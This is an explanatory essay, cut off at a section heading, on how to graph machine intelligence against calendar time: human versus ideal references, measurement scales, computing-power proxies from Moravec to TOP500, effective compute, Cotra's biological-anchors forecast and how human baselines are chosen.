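# Plotting machine intelligence against calendar time: computing power, human references and ideal references

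## What a graph of machine intelligence by year must settle

Researchers, forecasters and governments often want to plot the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) on a graph, with calendar years along the bottom and some measure of machine intelligence up the side. The vertical axis is the difficult one, because intelligence has no agreed unit or even definition. Legg and Hutter (2007) began *Universal Intelligence* by admitting that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", and thought the problem was worst for artificial systems that differ greatly from humans.

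Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, discussed graphing machine intelligence by year in a talk that August at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a forum post listing the recordings, gives the talk's title as "Universal measures of intelligence". According to notes by the technology blogger Brian Wang, Legg showed the speed of supercomputers by year, said he wanted machine intelligence by year, and asked whether to use a human or an ideal model of intelligence. The notes are rough and misspell at least one name, so they are more reliable for Legg's argument than for his exact wording.

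### Human or ideal, inside or outside

Legg drew two distinctions, which together give four questions. The first is between comparing a machine with people and comparing it with the best that any reasoner could do. The second is between examining the machine's internal workings and examining its external behaviour.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had divided the field in nearly the same way in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They sorted the goals of AI research into building systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* names thinkers who hold each position, and these thinkers fit Legg's questions as well.

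| Question about the machine | Compared with | Tester looks at | Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it think as people do? | People | Internal workings | John Haugeland |
| Does it behave as people do? | People | External behaviour | Alan Turing |
| Does it reason as it ideally should? | An ideal | Internal workings | Patrick Winston |
| Does it act as well as it ideally could? | An ideal | External behaviour | Russell and Norvig |

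The "niel block" in Wang's notes is most likely a misspelling of Ned Block, the philosopher who gave a well-known reason for examining how a machine works inside. In Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Block imagined a machine that passes by finding every reply in a giant lookup table. Few people would call it intelligent, even though its behaviour would be perfect. Years later, commenters on *The Flawed Turing Test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, were still arguing over the case. One of them granted that there are far too many possible conversations for any table to hold, but pointed out that a designer can foresee the decisive questions and store answers to those. That weaker version of the objection matters to anyone plotting test scores, since scores may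 rise partly because designers get to know the test.

Legg nevertheless chose an ideal, external measure of intelligence. He argued that a machine that cures cancer is valuable however it works. By the same reasoning, it need not resemble a human researcher. He allowed an exception for mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer. Inner workings matter there because a program that only behaved like the person might convince relatives without preserving the person.

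Russell and Norvig also belong in the ideal and external corner, and Russell's work shows that there is more than one ideal to choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent *f*, meaning anything that turns what it perceives into actions, in a class of environments *E*. A performance measure *U* grades what happens, and *V*(*f*, *E*, *U*) is the grade the agent can expect. The perfectly rational agent is the *f* that maximizes *V*. For chess, anyone can specify such an agent in a few lines (search every continuation to the end of the game), but no computer could finish the search. Russell therefore prefers what he calls bounded optimality, the best program that can run on a given machine.

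The choice between these two ideals would change the graph. A chess computer falls short of perfect play partly because it lacks computing power, but it falls short of the best program for its own hardware only because of what its programmers missed. The second standard rises as hardware improves, so chess computers could get stronger each year while the line stayed flat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a more direct answer that goes back to the founders of the field: intelligent machines are those that do well on intelligence tests. Thomas Evans's program ANALOGY (1968) solved the geometric puzzles found in such tests. Test scores suit a graph by year better than Turing's proposal does, because they can rise every year, while a pass on Turing's pass-or-fail test is a single event.

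### Benchmark, reference, proxy, frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A reference is a level of performance to compare a system's score with. A human reference is based on what specified people achieve on the same tasks, and an ideal reference is the best performance possible in principle.

Suppose trained people average 70 on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and a system scores 62 one year and 80 the next. If the reference is human performance, the system has overtaken people, which is the only result a newspaper would report. Its gap to a perfect score has shrunk from 38 points to 20.

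A proxy is a quantity plotted because it is easy to measure and is assumed to rise and fall with intelligence. Legg's supercomputer speeds are a proxy if they stand in for the graph he wanted. The frontier is the best score that any system has reached up to a given date. If the best new systems of three successive years score 40, 55 and 50, the frontier is 40, 55 and 55. The frontier can never fall, so a year in which the best new system scores lower than earlier ones appears as a flat stretch.

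### What kind of number goes on the axis

After choosing a benchmark and a reference, the plotter still has to decide what the heights of the points show. The standard vocabulary for this comes from a dispute in psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent most of the 1930s on whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its 19 members finished as divided as they had started. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that the dispute was really about the word "measurement", and that there are different kinds of scale. He distinguished them by which changes someone can make to the numbers while the scale still serves its purpose.

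| Scale | Changes that do no harm | Example | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | This system is better than that one |
| Interval | Multiplying by a constant and adding a constant | Celsius, Fahrenheit | Progress is accelerating |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a constant only | Kelvin, length | This system is twice as capable |

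(Stevens had a further kind, nominal, in which numbers are only labels, as on football shirts. It is no use for an axis.)

Temperature shows the difference between an interval and a ratio scale. OnlineStatBook's *Levels of Measurement* gives the example that 80 degrees is not "twice as hot" as 40. If those temperatures are in Fahrenheit, they convert to 26.7 and 4.4 in Celsius, and the ratio rises from two to six. In kelvin, which has a true zero, the higher temperature is only about 8 percent greater. But equal differences stay equal after conversion. The rises from 40 to 60 and from 60 to 80 degrees Fahrenheit are also equal to each other in Celsius.

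Exam marks are weaker than either. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 table in which Stevens classed raw scores as ordinal. He listed standard scores, which restate a mark as a distance from the average, as interval, but with a question mark. Suppose the best system of each year sits the same exam, and the results over three years are 50, 80 and 95 percent correct. The gains are 30 and 15 percentage points, so progress seems to be slowing. If we instead count right answers per wrong answer, the results are 1, 4 and 19, with gains of 3 and 15, and progress seems to be speeding up. Both measures rank the years the same way but imply opposite conclusions about acceleration, and the marks alone cannot show which is right. Someone who says that AI progress is speeding up therefore needs a reason to think that equal distances on the axis represent equal amounts of ability.

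Saying that one system is "twice as capable" as another requires still more, because the ratio depends on where the scale puts zero. Suppose two systems answer 40 and 80 questions out of 100, so that one mark is double the other. If the examiner adds 50 easy questions that both get right, the marks become 90 and 130, a ratio of 1.44. The zero has moved, but neither system has changed. A reader who cares only about the number of answers can still say that 80 is twice 40, but that ratio doesn't show that one system has twice the ability.

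Systems cannot always be ranked even from better to worse. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes measurement as a mapping from a relation between systems, such as "is at least as capable as", to a relation between numbers. The mapping works only if the first relation behaves like an order. Suppose system A scores 90, 50 and 70 in mathematics, law and programming, while B scores 70, 90 and 50 and C scores 50, 70 and 90. A beats B in two of the three subjects, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. "Better in most subjects" is therefore circular, and no set of heights on an axis can represent it. Averaging removes the circle by giving all three systems 70, but this amounts to deciding that the three subjects count equally.

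Recent work has tried to build stronger scales than raw scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, and predicts each score from the difference between the two. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the zero is arbitrary and the scale is an interval scale at best. How far it can be treated as one depends on the S-shaped curve that the paper assumes between the difference and the score.

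A ratio scale is harder to establish. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) reports a first check on one candidate, which rates test items by how much description they need from a chosen language model. Replacing the describing model should change only the unit, as converting kelvin to rankine does, and not shift the zero, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. Compared with Qwen3-14B, using the weaker Qwen3-8B made the measured abilities of twelve systems about 1.46 times as large, and using Phi-4-reasoning left them about the same. This is encouraging, but the check was not one of the paper's research questions and covered only three describing models.

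Stevens thought intelligence could usefully be assessed on ordinal scales that approximate interval scales, without defining zero intelligence, because human attributes vary little compared with their distance from zero. This reasoning works for a school class but poorly for machines, since a graph covering several decades has to include programs that could do almost nothing.

How strictly to apply Stevens's scheme is disputed. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its later users ignored both the early criticisms and decades of developments in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores is improper, but he found it often fruitful and saw no good in outlawing it. The scale types are more useful for warning about the conclusions drawn from a calculation than for forbidding the calculation.

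*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes a threshold of the AI company Anthropic that depends partly on whether AI capabilities are advancing at double the rate expected without significant help from AI. Checking this requires a scale with equal steps but not a true zero, because a rate is calculated from differences, and any offset in the scale cancels. For example, if the temperature rises from 40 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit in one hour and from 50 to 70 in the next, the second rise is also double the first in Celsius, which has a different zero.

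### The decisions, in order

Anyone drawing the graph has five things to decide, and each choice narrows those after it.

1. The question. Forecasters want a date from such a graph: the year in which the line reaches a level where something important changes, such as machines taking over most office work. They also want to see early whether the line is bending, because a bend moves every later date.
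2. The reference. A question about jobs calls for a comparison with the people who hold them, while a question about how much room for improvement remains calls for an ideal.
3. The unit. It has to be strong enough for the claim. The reference can help here: *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compares familiar human reference points to the freezing and boiling of water, which fix two marks on a thermometer. The steps between the marks still need a justification of their own.
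4. The systems and their dates. The plotter can show every system or only the frontier, and can date a system by its announcement, its release or the day of the test.
5. The fitted curve. A straight line and an exponential can both pass close to the same few points and then part company within a couple of years.

In practice, people often start at the fourth step, with whatever scores are available, and so adopt the reference and unit chosen by the benchmark's creators.

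*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rightly starts with a question and chooses its measurements to suit it. It asks whether progress has sped up, so it does not need a human reference. It measures progress by scores on a benchmark, which must have several years of results and not be close to saturation, the point where systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark can no longer show further gains. It then fits a baseline trend for each company, and mentions the frontier of the whole industry as an alternative.

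A made-up example shows why that last choice matters. Suppose one company's best scores in three successive years are 20, 30 and 40, and its only rival's are 10, 35 and 60. The company's own trend is 10 points a year. The frontier, which is the higher of the two scores each year, goes from 20 to 35 to 60, so its trend averages 20 points a year. If the company gains 20 points in the fourth year, that is twice its own trend but only equal to the frontier's.

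## Computing power as a stand-in for intelligence

Computing power has the longest record of the quantities that people have plotted in place of intelligence. Engineers can measure it, figures go back to the mechanical calculators of 1900, and speed in arithmetic operations per second (FLOPS) forms a ratio scale. Using it as a proxy assumes that faster machines are more intelligent in some regular way.

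The roboticist Hans Moravec defended that assumption in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), where he argued that AI programs improve about as quickly as their programmers get faster computers. Many of his examples came from computer vision. At 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) a computer could follow a white line on a mottled background, at 10 MIPS complicated grey patches, and at 100 MIPS a road. Chess programs also improved as computing power grew. Between 1956 and 1997 the rating of the best programs rose from about 800 to over 2700, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. That is some 80 rating points for each of about 23 doublings, although better opening libraries and scoring rules also contributed.

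### How Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg built their graphs

Moravec compared brains with computers by starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A human retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take about 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

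Scaling by size is the weak step. Moravec also gives neuron counts, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given a million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. He offered chess as a check on his figure. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of the estimate for a brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. But nobody had measured that efficiency separately, and one-thirtieth is simply the value that makes the two estimates agree.

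Moravec used this conversion rate to put animals and machines on one scale. He rated a 100-MIPS robot as equal to a housefly with 100,000 neurons. He then plotted 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997 by the MIPS that $1,000 would buy, using a logarithmic axis. Steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line on this axis, but the points curved upwards. He extended the curve to 100 million MIPS and predicted that home computers would match the human brain before 2030.

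Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used nearly the same axis. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculators and computers by speed per $1,000. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth, because the rate of growth was itself growing. He later fitted a formula to twentieth-century data in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

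log₁₀ S = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

For 2023 the power of 3.4 is 4.5, and log₁₀ S is 16.03. Kurzweil assumed that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce the function of every brain region, so the formula gave him 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy that much computing. Simulating the details of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19, a thousand times more. In the formula this delays the date only until 2031 or 2032, because by then speed per dollar doubles in less than a year, so the exact estimate for the brain matters little if the acceleration is real.

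In an end-of-year blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg (2009) plotted the estimated scores of the fastest computers of the previous 50 years on the LINPACK benchmark, without accounting for price. The first two points after 2010 represented supercomputers already under construction, and a grey point at 2019 marked the first machine expected to reach 10^18 FLOPS (one exaflop per second). Legg predicted about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed a little after 2020. He gave an earlier date in the August 2010 talk in which he asked for a better vertical axis. According to both Brian Wang's notes and a report by SmartData Collective, he expected 10^20 by about 2025.

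In the LINPACK test, a computer solves a very large set of simultaneous linear equations using 64-bit numbers. The equations are dense, meaning that nearly every unknown appears in nearly every equation. Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ operations, and the testers divide that number by the time taken to get the score. Ten million equations need about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, so a machine that solves them in 11 minutes scores about 10^18 FLOPS. The TOP500 project has used LINPACK scores to rank the world's fastest computers twice a year since 1993.

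### Scoring the hardware forecasts

In November 2009 the fastest machine on the list scored about 1.76 × 10^15 FLOPS, so Legg's prediction of 10^18 for 2020 required a doubling roughly every 14 months. The leader in November 2020, Japan's Fugaku, scored 4.42 × 10^17, short of the prediction by a factor of 2.3. The American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in June 2022, about a year and a half late, which is a small error for a forecast of nearly 600-fold growth.

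The forecasts of 10^20 look much worse. El Capitan led TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) list with 1.809 × 10^18, 55 times less than the figure in Legg's talk. The Chinese machine LineShine leads the newest list, published in November 2026, with 2.198 × 10^18, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The top ten had not changed since June. To reach 10^20 before 2030, the record would have to rise 45-fold in about three years, doubling every seven months.

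Converting these shortfalls into years requires an assumption about future growth. At a doubling every 14 months, the pace Legg needed for 2020, the list's record would reach 10^20 in 2033. But the record has recently grown far more slowly. Frontier's first score was 1.10 × 10^18, and LineShine doubled it four years later, in June 2026. At that pace, the record would reach 10^20 around 2048.

| Legg's forecast | Fastest listed machine | Too slow by | Delay |
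|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 by 2020 | Fugaku, November 2020 | 2.3 times | 1.5 years |
| 10^20 by 2025 | El Capitan, November 2025 | 55 times | 7 years at 14-month doublings, 23 at four-year doublings |
| 10^20 before 2030 | LineShine, November 2026 | 45 times, with three years left | 3 years at 14-month doublings, 19 at four-year doublings |

The list is incomplete because owners decide whether to submit a score. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several machines of about 10^18 FLOPS but no longer took part. The 2020 forecast may therefore have been closer than the table shows, but machines of that size would still fall far short of the forecasts of 10^20 FLOPS.

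### Legg's date for human-level AI

Legg had predicted for ten years that roughly human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2025, a date he did not read off the graph. In the 2009 post he wrote down a full probability distribution for the first time. Its mode, the most likely year, was about 2025, and its mean was 2028, later than the mode because he also gave some probability to the 2030s. His 90 percent range ran from 2018 to 2036.

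He reasoned mainly from neuroscience and machine learning. Computing power, he wrote, was "unlikely to be the issue anymore", and the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help, since it makes the search for algorithms easier and lets researchers use less efficient ones. He guessed that within ten years methods such as deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, could do the job of the brain's cortex.

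In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90 percent confident of an 18-year window when people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields gave roughly similar dates, but conceded that this was quite likely a selection effect. The year he thought most likely has passed without agreement that human-level AI exists, though he had predicted that sceptics would deny it, and his range has ten years left. His large error about supercomputers in 2025 is weak evidence about this forecast, because he had already concluded that hardware was no longer the bottleneck.

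### How much computing a brain does

Legg conveyed the scale of 10^20 FLOPS by comparing it with the number of neurons in all human brains combined, but a neuron does more than one operation a second. 10^20 FLOPS equals 10,000 brains by Kurzweil's lower figure and a million by Moravec's. Grace (2015) also cites a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who considered emulating a brain at several levels of detail. They estimated that a simulation tracking the electrical spikes of every neuron would need 10^18 FLOPS, which makes 10^20 FLOPS equal to only 100 brains.

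These authors disagree partly because they are estimating different things. Moravec estimated the computing power needed by the most efficient program that does what the brain does, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the power needed by a copy that works in the same way. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, groups the methods into four. One counts the operations needed to imitate neurons and their connections. Another, Moravec's, scales up from an artificial system that already does part of the brain's work. The third is based on physical limits on computation, and the fourth on the amount of information the brain moves around.

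Uncertainty builds up quickly in the counting method. Moravec counts 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each passes on between 0.1 and 10 spikes a second, and imitating the effect of one spike takes between 1 and 100 operations, the estimate ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS.

On a graph by year, that range makes the date uncertain. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If speed doubles every 14 months, the line takes between 15 and 16 years to rise from the bottom of the range to the top. If speed doubles every four years, as the TOP500 record has since 2022, it takes 53 years.

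Even if we knew the brain's processing power exactly, we would not know what a machine with the same power could do. The supercomputer LineShine has the processing power of about 22,000 human brains by Moravec's estimate (counting one floating-point operation as one instruction), but no one thinks that a supercomputer running weather simulations is that intelligent. *Singularity missed* (2024), a post on Piekniewski's blog, complains that people usually argue over where brains should go on Kurzweil's chart and never ask whether they belong there. The complaint is fair if the chart is meant to measure intelligence, but the comparison still makes sense as an estimate of the hardware that a sufficiently good program would need.

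### Which computer belongs on the graph

In an exchange published with Moravec's paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to drive progress. He pointed out that if progress depends on the median researcher's machine, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. He also raised the alternative that progress depends on the fastest machine available to any AI researcher.

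According to Moravec, ordinary computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. In the 1950s, AI groups used the largest machines of the day. As funding tightened and the number of groups grew, they moved to cheaper machines, and by the mid-1980s a typical researcher had a $10,000 workstation that was no faster than the computers of the 1960s. A graph of the world's fastest computers over those thirty years would therefore greatly overstate the growth in computing power available to AI programs.

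The mismatch has now reversed, with the TOP500 list showing a slowdown in computing during the AI industry's biggest expansion. The total speed of the 500 listed machines rose by only 4.4 percent in the six months to November 2026, and only 27 new machines joined, the fewest since the list began. Tom's Hardware explains that new hardware is going to AI data centres, few of which appear in the ranking. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

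Legg's forecast looks too cautious if these data centres count. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites Epoch AI figures that give the two largest AI sites the combined equivalent of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for much of AI training. Together, the two sites can therefore perform about 2 × 10^21 operations per second, twenty times the 10^20 that Legg expected before 2030. The comparison is generous because it combines two sites and uses the chips' rated speed rather than a measured one. LINPACK also requires 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower, but the 16-bit count is more relevant to AI.

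A graph of the fastest machine reflects both improvements in chips and how much governments and companies will spend, and these can change independently. If a company spends ten times as much, the line jumps without any advance in technology. LineShine is about 21 percent faster than El Capitan but uses 42 percent more electricity, so it raised the record despite doing less computing per watt. Moravec and Kurzweil avoided the effect of budgets by plotting the computing power that a fixed $1,000 could buy.

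### Speed without memory or communication

LINPACK is a favorable test of a computer's speed because its dense equations let the processors do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory. LineShine reaches about 80 percent of its theoretical peak on the test, according to TOP500 (2026). TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a benchmark that uses sparse equations, in which each unknown appears in only a few equations. Processors running HPCG spend most of their time waiting for data. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine at 22.00 petaflops (2.2 × 10^16 FLOPS), about 1 percent of its LINPACK score.

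The two benchmarks also produce different trends. El Capitan's LINPACK score is about four times Fugaku's, but its HPCG score is only 9 percent higher, at 17.41 petaflops compared with 16.00. If Legg had plotted HPCG scores, the line from the fastest machine of 2020 to the fastest of 2025 would be almost flat.

AI training falls somewhere between the two. It consists largely of dense arithmetic, which suits fast processors, but thousands of chips must also exchange results constantly. Brains' abilities may also depend more on their connections than on their speed. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a system can move information internally. It puts the brain between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, up to about ten times the performance of supercomputers at the time. Supercomputers had passed Moravec's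 figure for the brain's processing speed years earlier, so whether machines had overtaken brains depended on which hardware property was plotted.

### Better algorithms and effective compute

A graph of hardware also misses improvements in software. Researchers measure these by fixing a level of performance and finding how much computation programs from different years need to reach it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition, using the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off much of the interest in deep learning. By 2019, the most efficient program needed about 44 times less computation to do equally well, which means the requirement halved roughly every 16 months.

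Older evidence points to a similar or somewhat slower pace. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) mostly covered tasks outside machine learning. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes a summary of her results in which the computation needed for a fixed result halves every 13 to 36 months. More recent estimates for advanced AI show much faster progress. The same post uses an Epoch AI figure of a 3.0-fold efficiency gain per year, which halves the computation needed in under eight months.

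Halving the computing power a task needs every 36 months makes algorithms 10 times more efficient in ten years, while halving it every 13 months makes them about 600 times more efficient, and Epoch's rate makes them 59,000 times more efficient. Alexander attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of task, which he says can change the apparent speed of progress by a factor of ten. Researchers have already found most of the savings on easy tasks, but many remain to be found on harder ones.

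Effective compute combines the two kinds of progress by multiplying the computation used in a training run by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. According to the post, companies use about 3.6 times as much computation each year as they did the year before, because of higher spending, cheaper chips and longer training runs. Better algorithms multiply this by 3.0, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 10.7 a year (the inputs are rounded).

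Effective compute is a better measure to graph than raw speed because it gives credit to a researcher who gets the same result from a tenth of the hardware. But a model's position on the graph then depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that rate disagree. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train (FLOP counts total operations, while FLOPS counts operations per second). Suppose a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP, 100 times as much. If algorithms become 3.0 times as efficient each year, five years of progress multiplies this by 243, so the run has about 24,000 times GPT-3's effective compute. At 1.3 times a year, the multiplier is only 3.7, and the run has about 370 times GPT-3's effective compute.

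More fundamentally, effective compute cannot be calculated without measuring performance. To say that an algorithm is ten times more efficient, a researcher must first use a benchmark to decide that two programs have done equally well. Effective compute can't replace the measure of intelligence that Legg asked for because it already relies on one. It also doesn't show how much ability a given increase adds, since a system with ten times the effective compute may improve greatly on one task and hardly at all on another.

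Figures for computing power usually cover only training. Since about 2024, companies have improved results by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers. Two copies of the same model, with the same training compute, can therefore differ in ability if one is given more time per question.

### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

The most ambitious attempt to predict the date of human-level AI from computing power was the 2020 "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much effective compute it would take to train a human-level system and how quickly the available amount was growing, then calculated when there would be enough.

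Cotra estimated the amount of computation required using several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. One was all the computation that animal brains performed over the course of evolution. The most influential anchor started from the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the report, describes the steps. Cotra assumed a model with about 10^15 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, compared with about 10^11 in GPT-3. Each parameter would contribute about 10 FLOP. From trends in earlier machine-learning projects, she estimated that training such a model would take H × 10^30 FLOP, where H is the horizon, or how long the system must wait to learn whether an action was a good one. The horizon is a second for a slot machine and might be ten years for founding a company.

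With H in seconds, a horizon of 10^5 seconds (a little over a day) gives 10^35 FLOP, which is 12 powers of ten above GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra, and Tom Davidson in an updated model of 2023, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. (By coincidence, this is also Epoch's rate for computation alone.) At that rate, growth of 12 powers of ten takes about 22 years, which from 2020 gives roughly 2042. At Epoch's rate for effective compute, 10.7-fold a year, it takes under 12 years, which gives about 2032.

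The published models are more complicated than this division, but their dates shift in a similar way. Cotra's gave a median of about 2053. Davidson's, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, gave 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

Nearly all of the error came from the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they assumed that algorithms improved by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch's figure is 200 percent. Cotra had relied mainly on the AlexNet study. She thought that progress on a narrow benchmark might exaggerate progress towards human-level AI, so she lowered her estimate. She said she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist had identified it as a weak point, though his chief complaint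 was that the forecast depended on Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on chips. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected a change of approach that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. Engineers in 1900 could not have built aeroplanes by using existing methods more efficiently, yet by 1920 they were building them. He also argued that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Either way, human-level AI would come earlier than Cotra forecast.

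Astral Codex Ten concludes that no such change of approach had happened by 2026. The evidence on that point favours Cotra, since progress kept following measurable trends in computation. Yudkowsky's argument for an earlier date has held up better, although the acceleration came from existing methods rather than a replacement.

One commenter at Astral Codex Ten offered another explanation for Cotra's late date, suggesting that social pressure had largely settled it in advance. If her estimate for algorithms had been higher, the commenter argued, other inputs would have been adjusted to keep the date respectable. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's later revision shortened her forecast through about five changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that she had essentially one study to go on, which explains the low estimate for algorithms, and that most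 of her other inputs turned out well. Still, the later revision shows that the model had enough adjustable parts to support quite different dates.

The retrospective also does not test the model's most important assumption, that 10^35 FLOP is enough for human-level AI, because nobody has trained a system on that scale. Epoch's data cover only whether computation and algorithms grew as Cotra expected. Alexander counts the corrected model's date of 2030 in its favour because it matches current expectations, but those expectations are also forecasts, and some of them rely on the same trends in computing.

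### What a hardware curve can date

Hardware curves are useful for showing when a given amount of computation becomes affordable, and Moravec used his this way. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He nevertheless predicted humanlike machines for the 2020s, because he saw no reason to use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when people were plentiful and cheap. He focused instead on when the same computing power would cost $1,000.

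Moravec's record on hardware prices is good. Grace found in 2015 that recent prices were in line with his earlier estimates, although by 2009 Moravec had become more cautious and allowed another 20 to 30 years. Legg mentioned in 2009 that a desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards could already reach about 10^13 FLOPS, a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

Moravec thought AI research would have to wait for cheap machines, but companies now build AI data centres that cost billions of dollars. A price curve can account for differences in spending if whoever plots it states a budget. Suppose a training run costs $64 million today and the price of computation halves every two years. A laboratory with $1 million to spend could afford the same run in 12 years, after six halvings. With $2 million, it could afford the run in 10 years.

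## Measuring machines against people

Anyone who plots machines' performance instead of their computing power needs something to compare the scores with, and people are the most familiar choice. On a graph by year, the human reference is usually a horizontal line, and readers look for the date when the machines cross it. The height of the line depends on whom the researchers test, under what conditions, and how they combine people's results into one number. Each of these decisions can change the crossing date even if the machines' scores stay the same.

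### Whom to test

In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), an Electronic Frontier Foundation project, Eckersley and Nasser called human performance "a very arbitrary standard" but used it because it is familiar. They distinguished tasks that most capable people can do, tasks that only the very best people or whole organisations can do, and tasks that no person or organisation can do.

Recent studies draw on different parts of that range. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can predict the results of scientific experiments, used specialists. About 74 percent of them held doctorates, and each answered questions in their own area. Without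 this matching, biologists answering physics questions would have lowered the expert baseline.

The right human group to compare machines with depends on the question the graph is meant to answer. Suppose the best system scores 72 and the best score rises 8 points a year, while ordinary adults average 55, specialists average 80 and the human record is 95. Machines passed ordinary adults about two years ago and will pass specialists in one year and the record holder in about three. All three dates are correct, but someone who wants to know when machines could match specialists needs the second.

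### Time, tools and pay

Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and external tools. Tools cause the most trouble, because if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what it remembers. Researchers can give people the internet too or deny it to both, but the two comparisons measure different abilities.

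*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, shows how much effort it takes to set a strong expert line. It recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts had the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems, and the same AI assistant to write their code. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, since those were the skills being tested.

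*TasteVal* therefore compares machines with experts who have just read up on the problem. Experts who hadn't done this reading would probably do worse, so the machines would seem to have caught up sooner.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) had looser rules. In that study, 424 online workers answered questions for £15 an hour and could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. On average they completed 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about three minutes per question. This is a reasonable picture of how people work now, but the human line will tend to rise as the AI tools improve, because it measures people using them.

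### How many people

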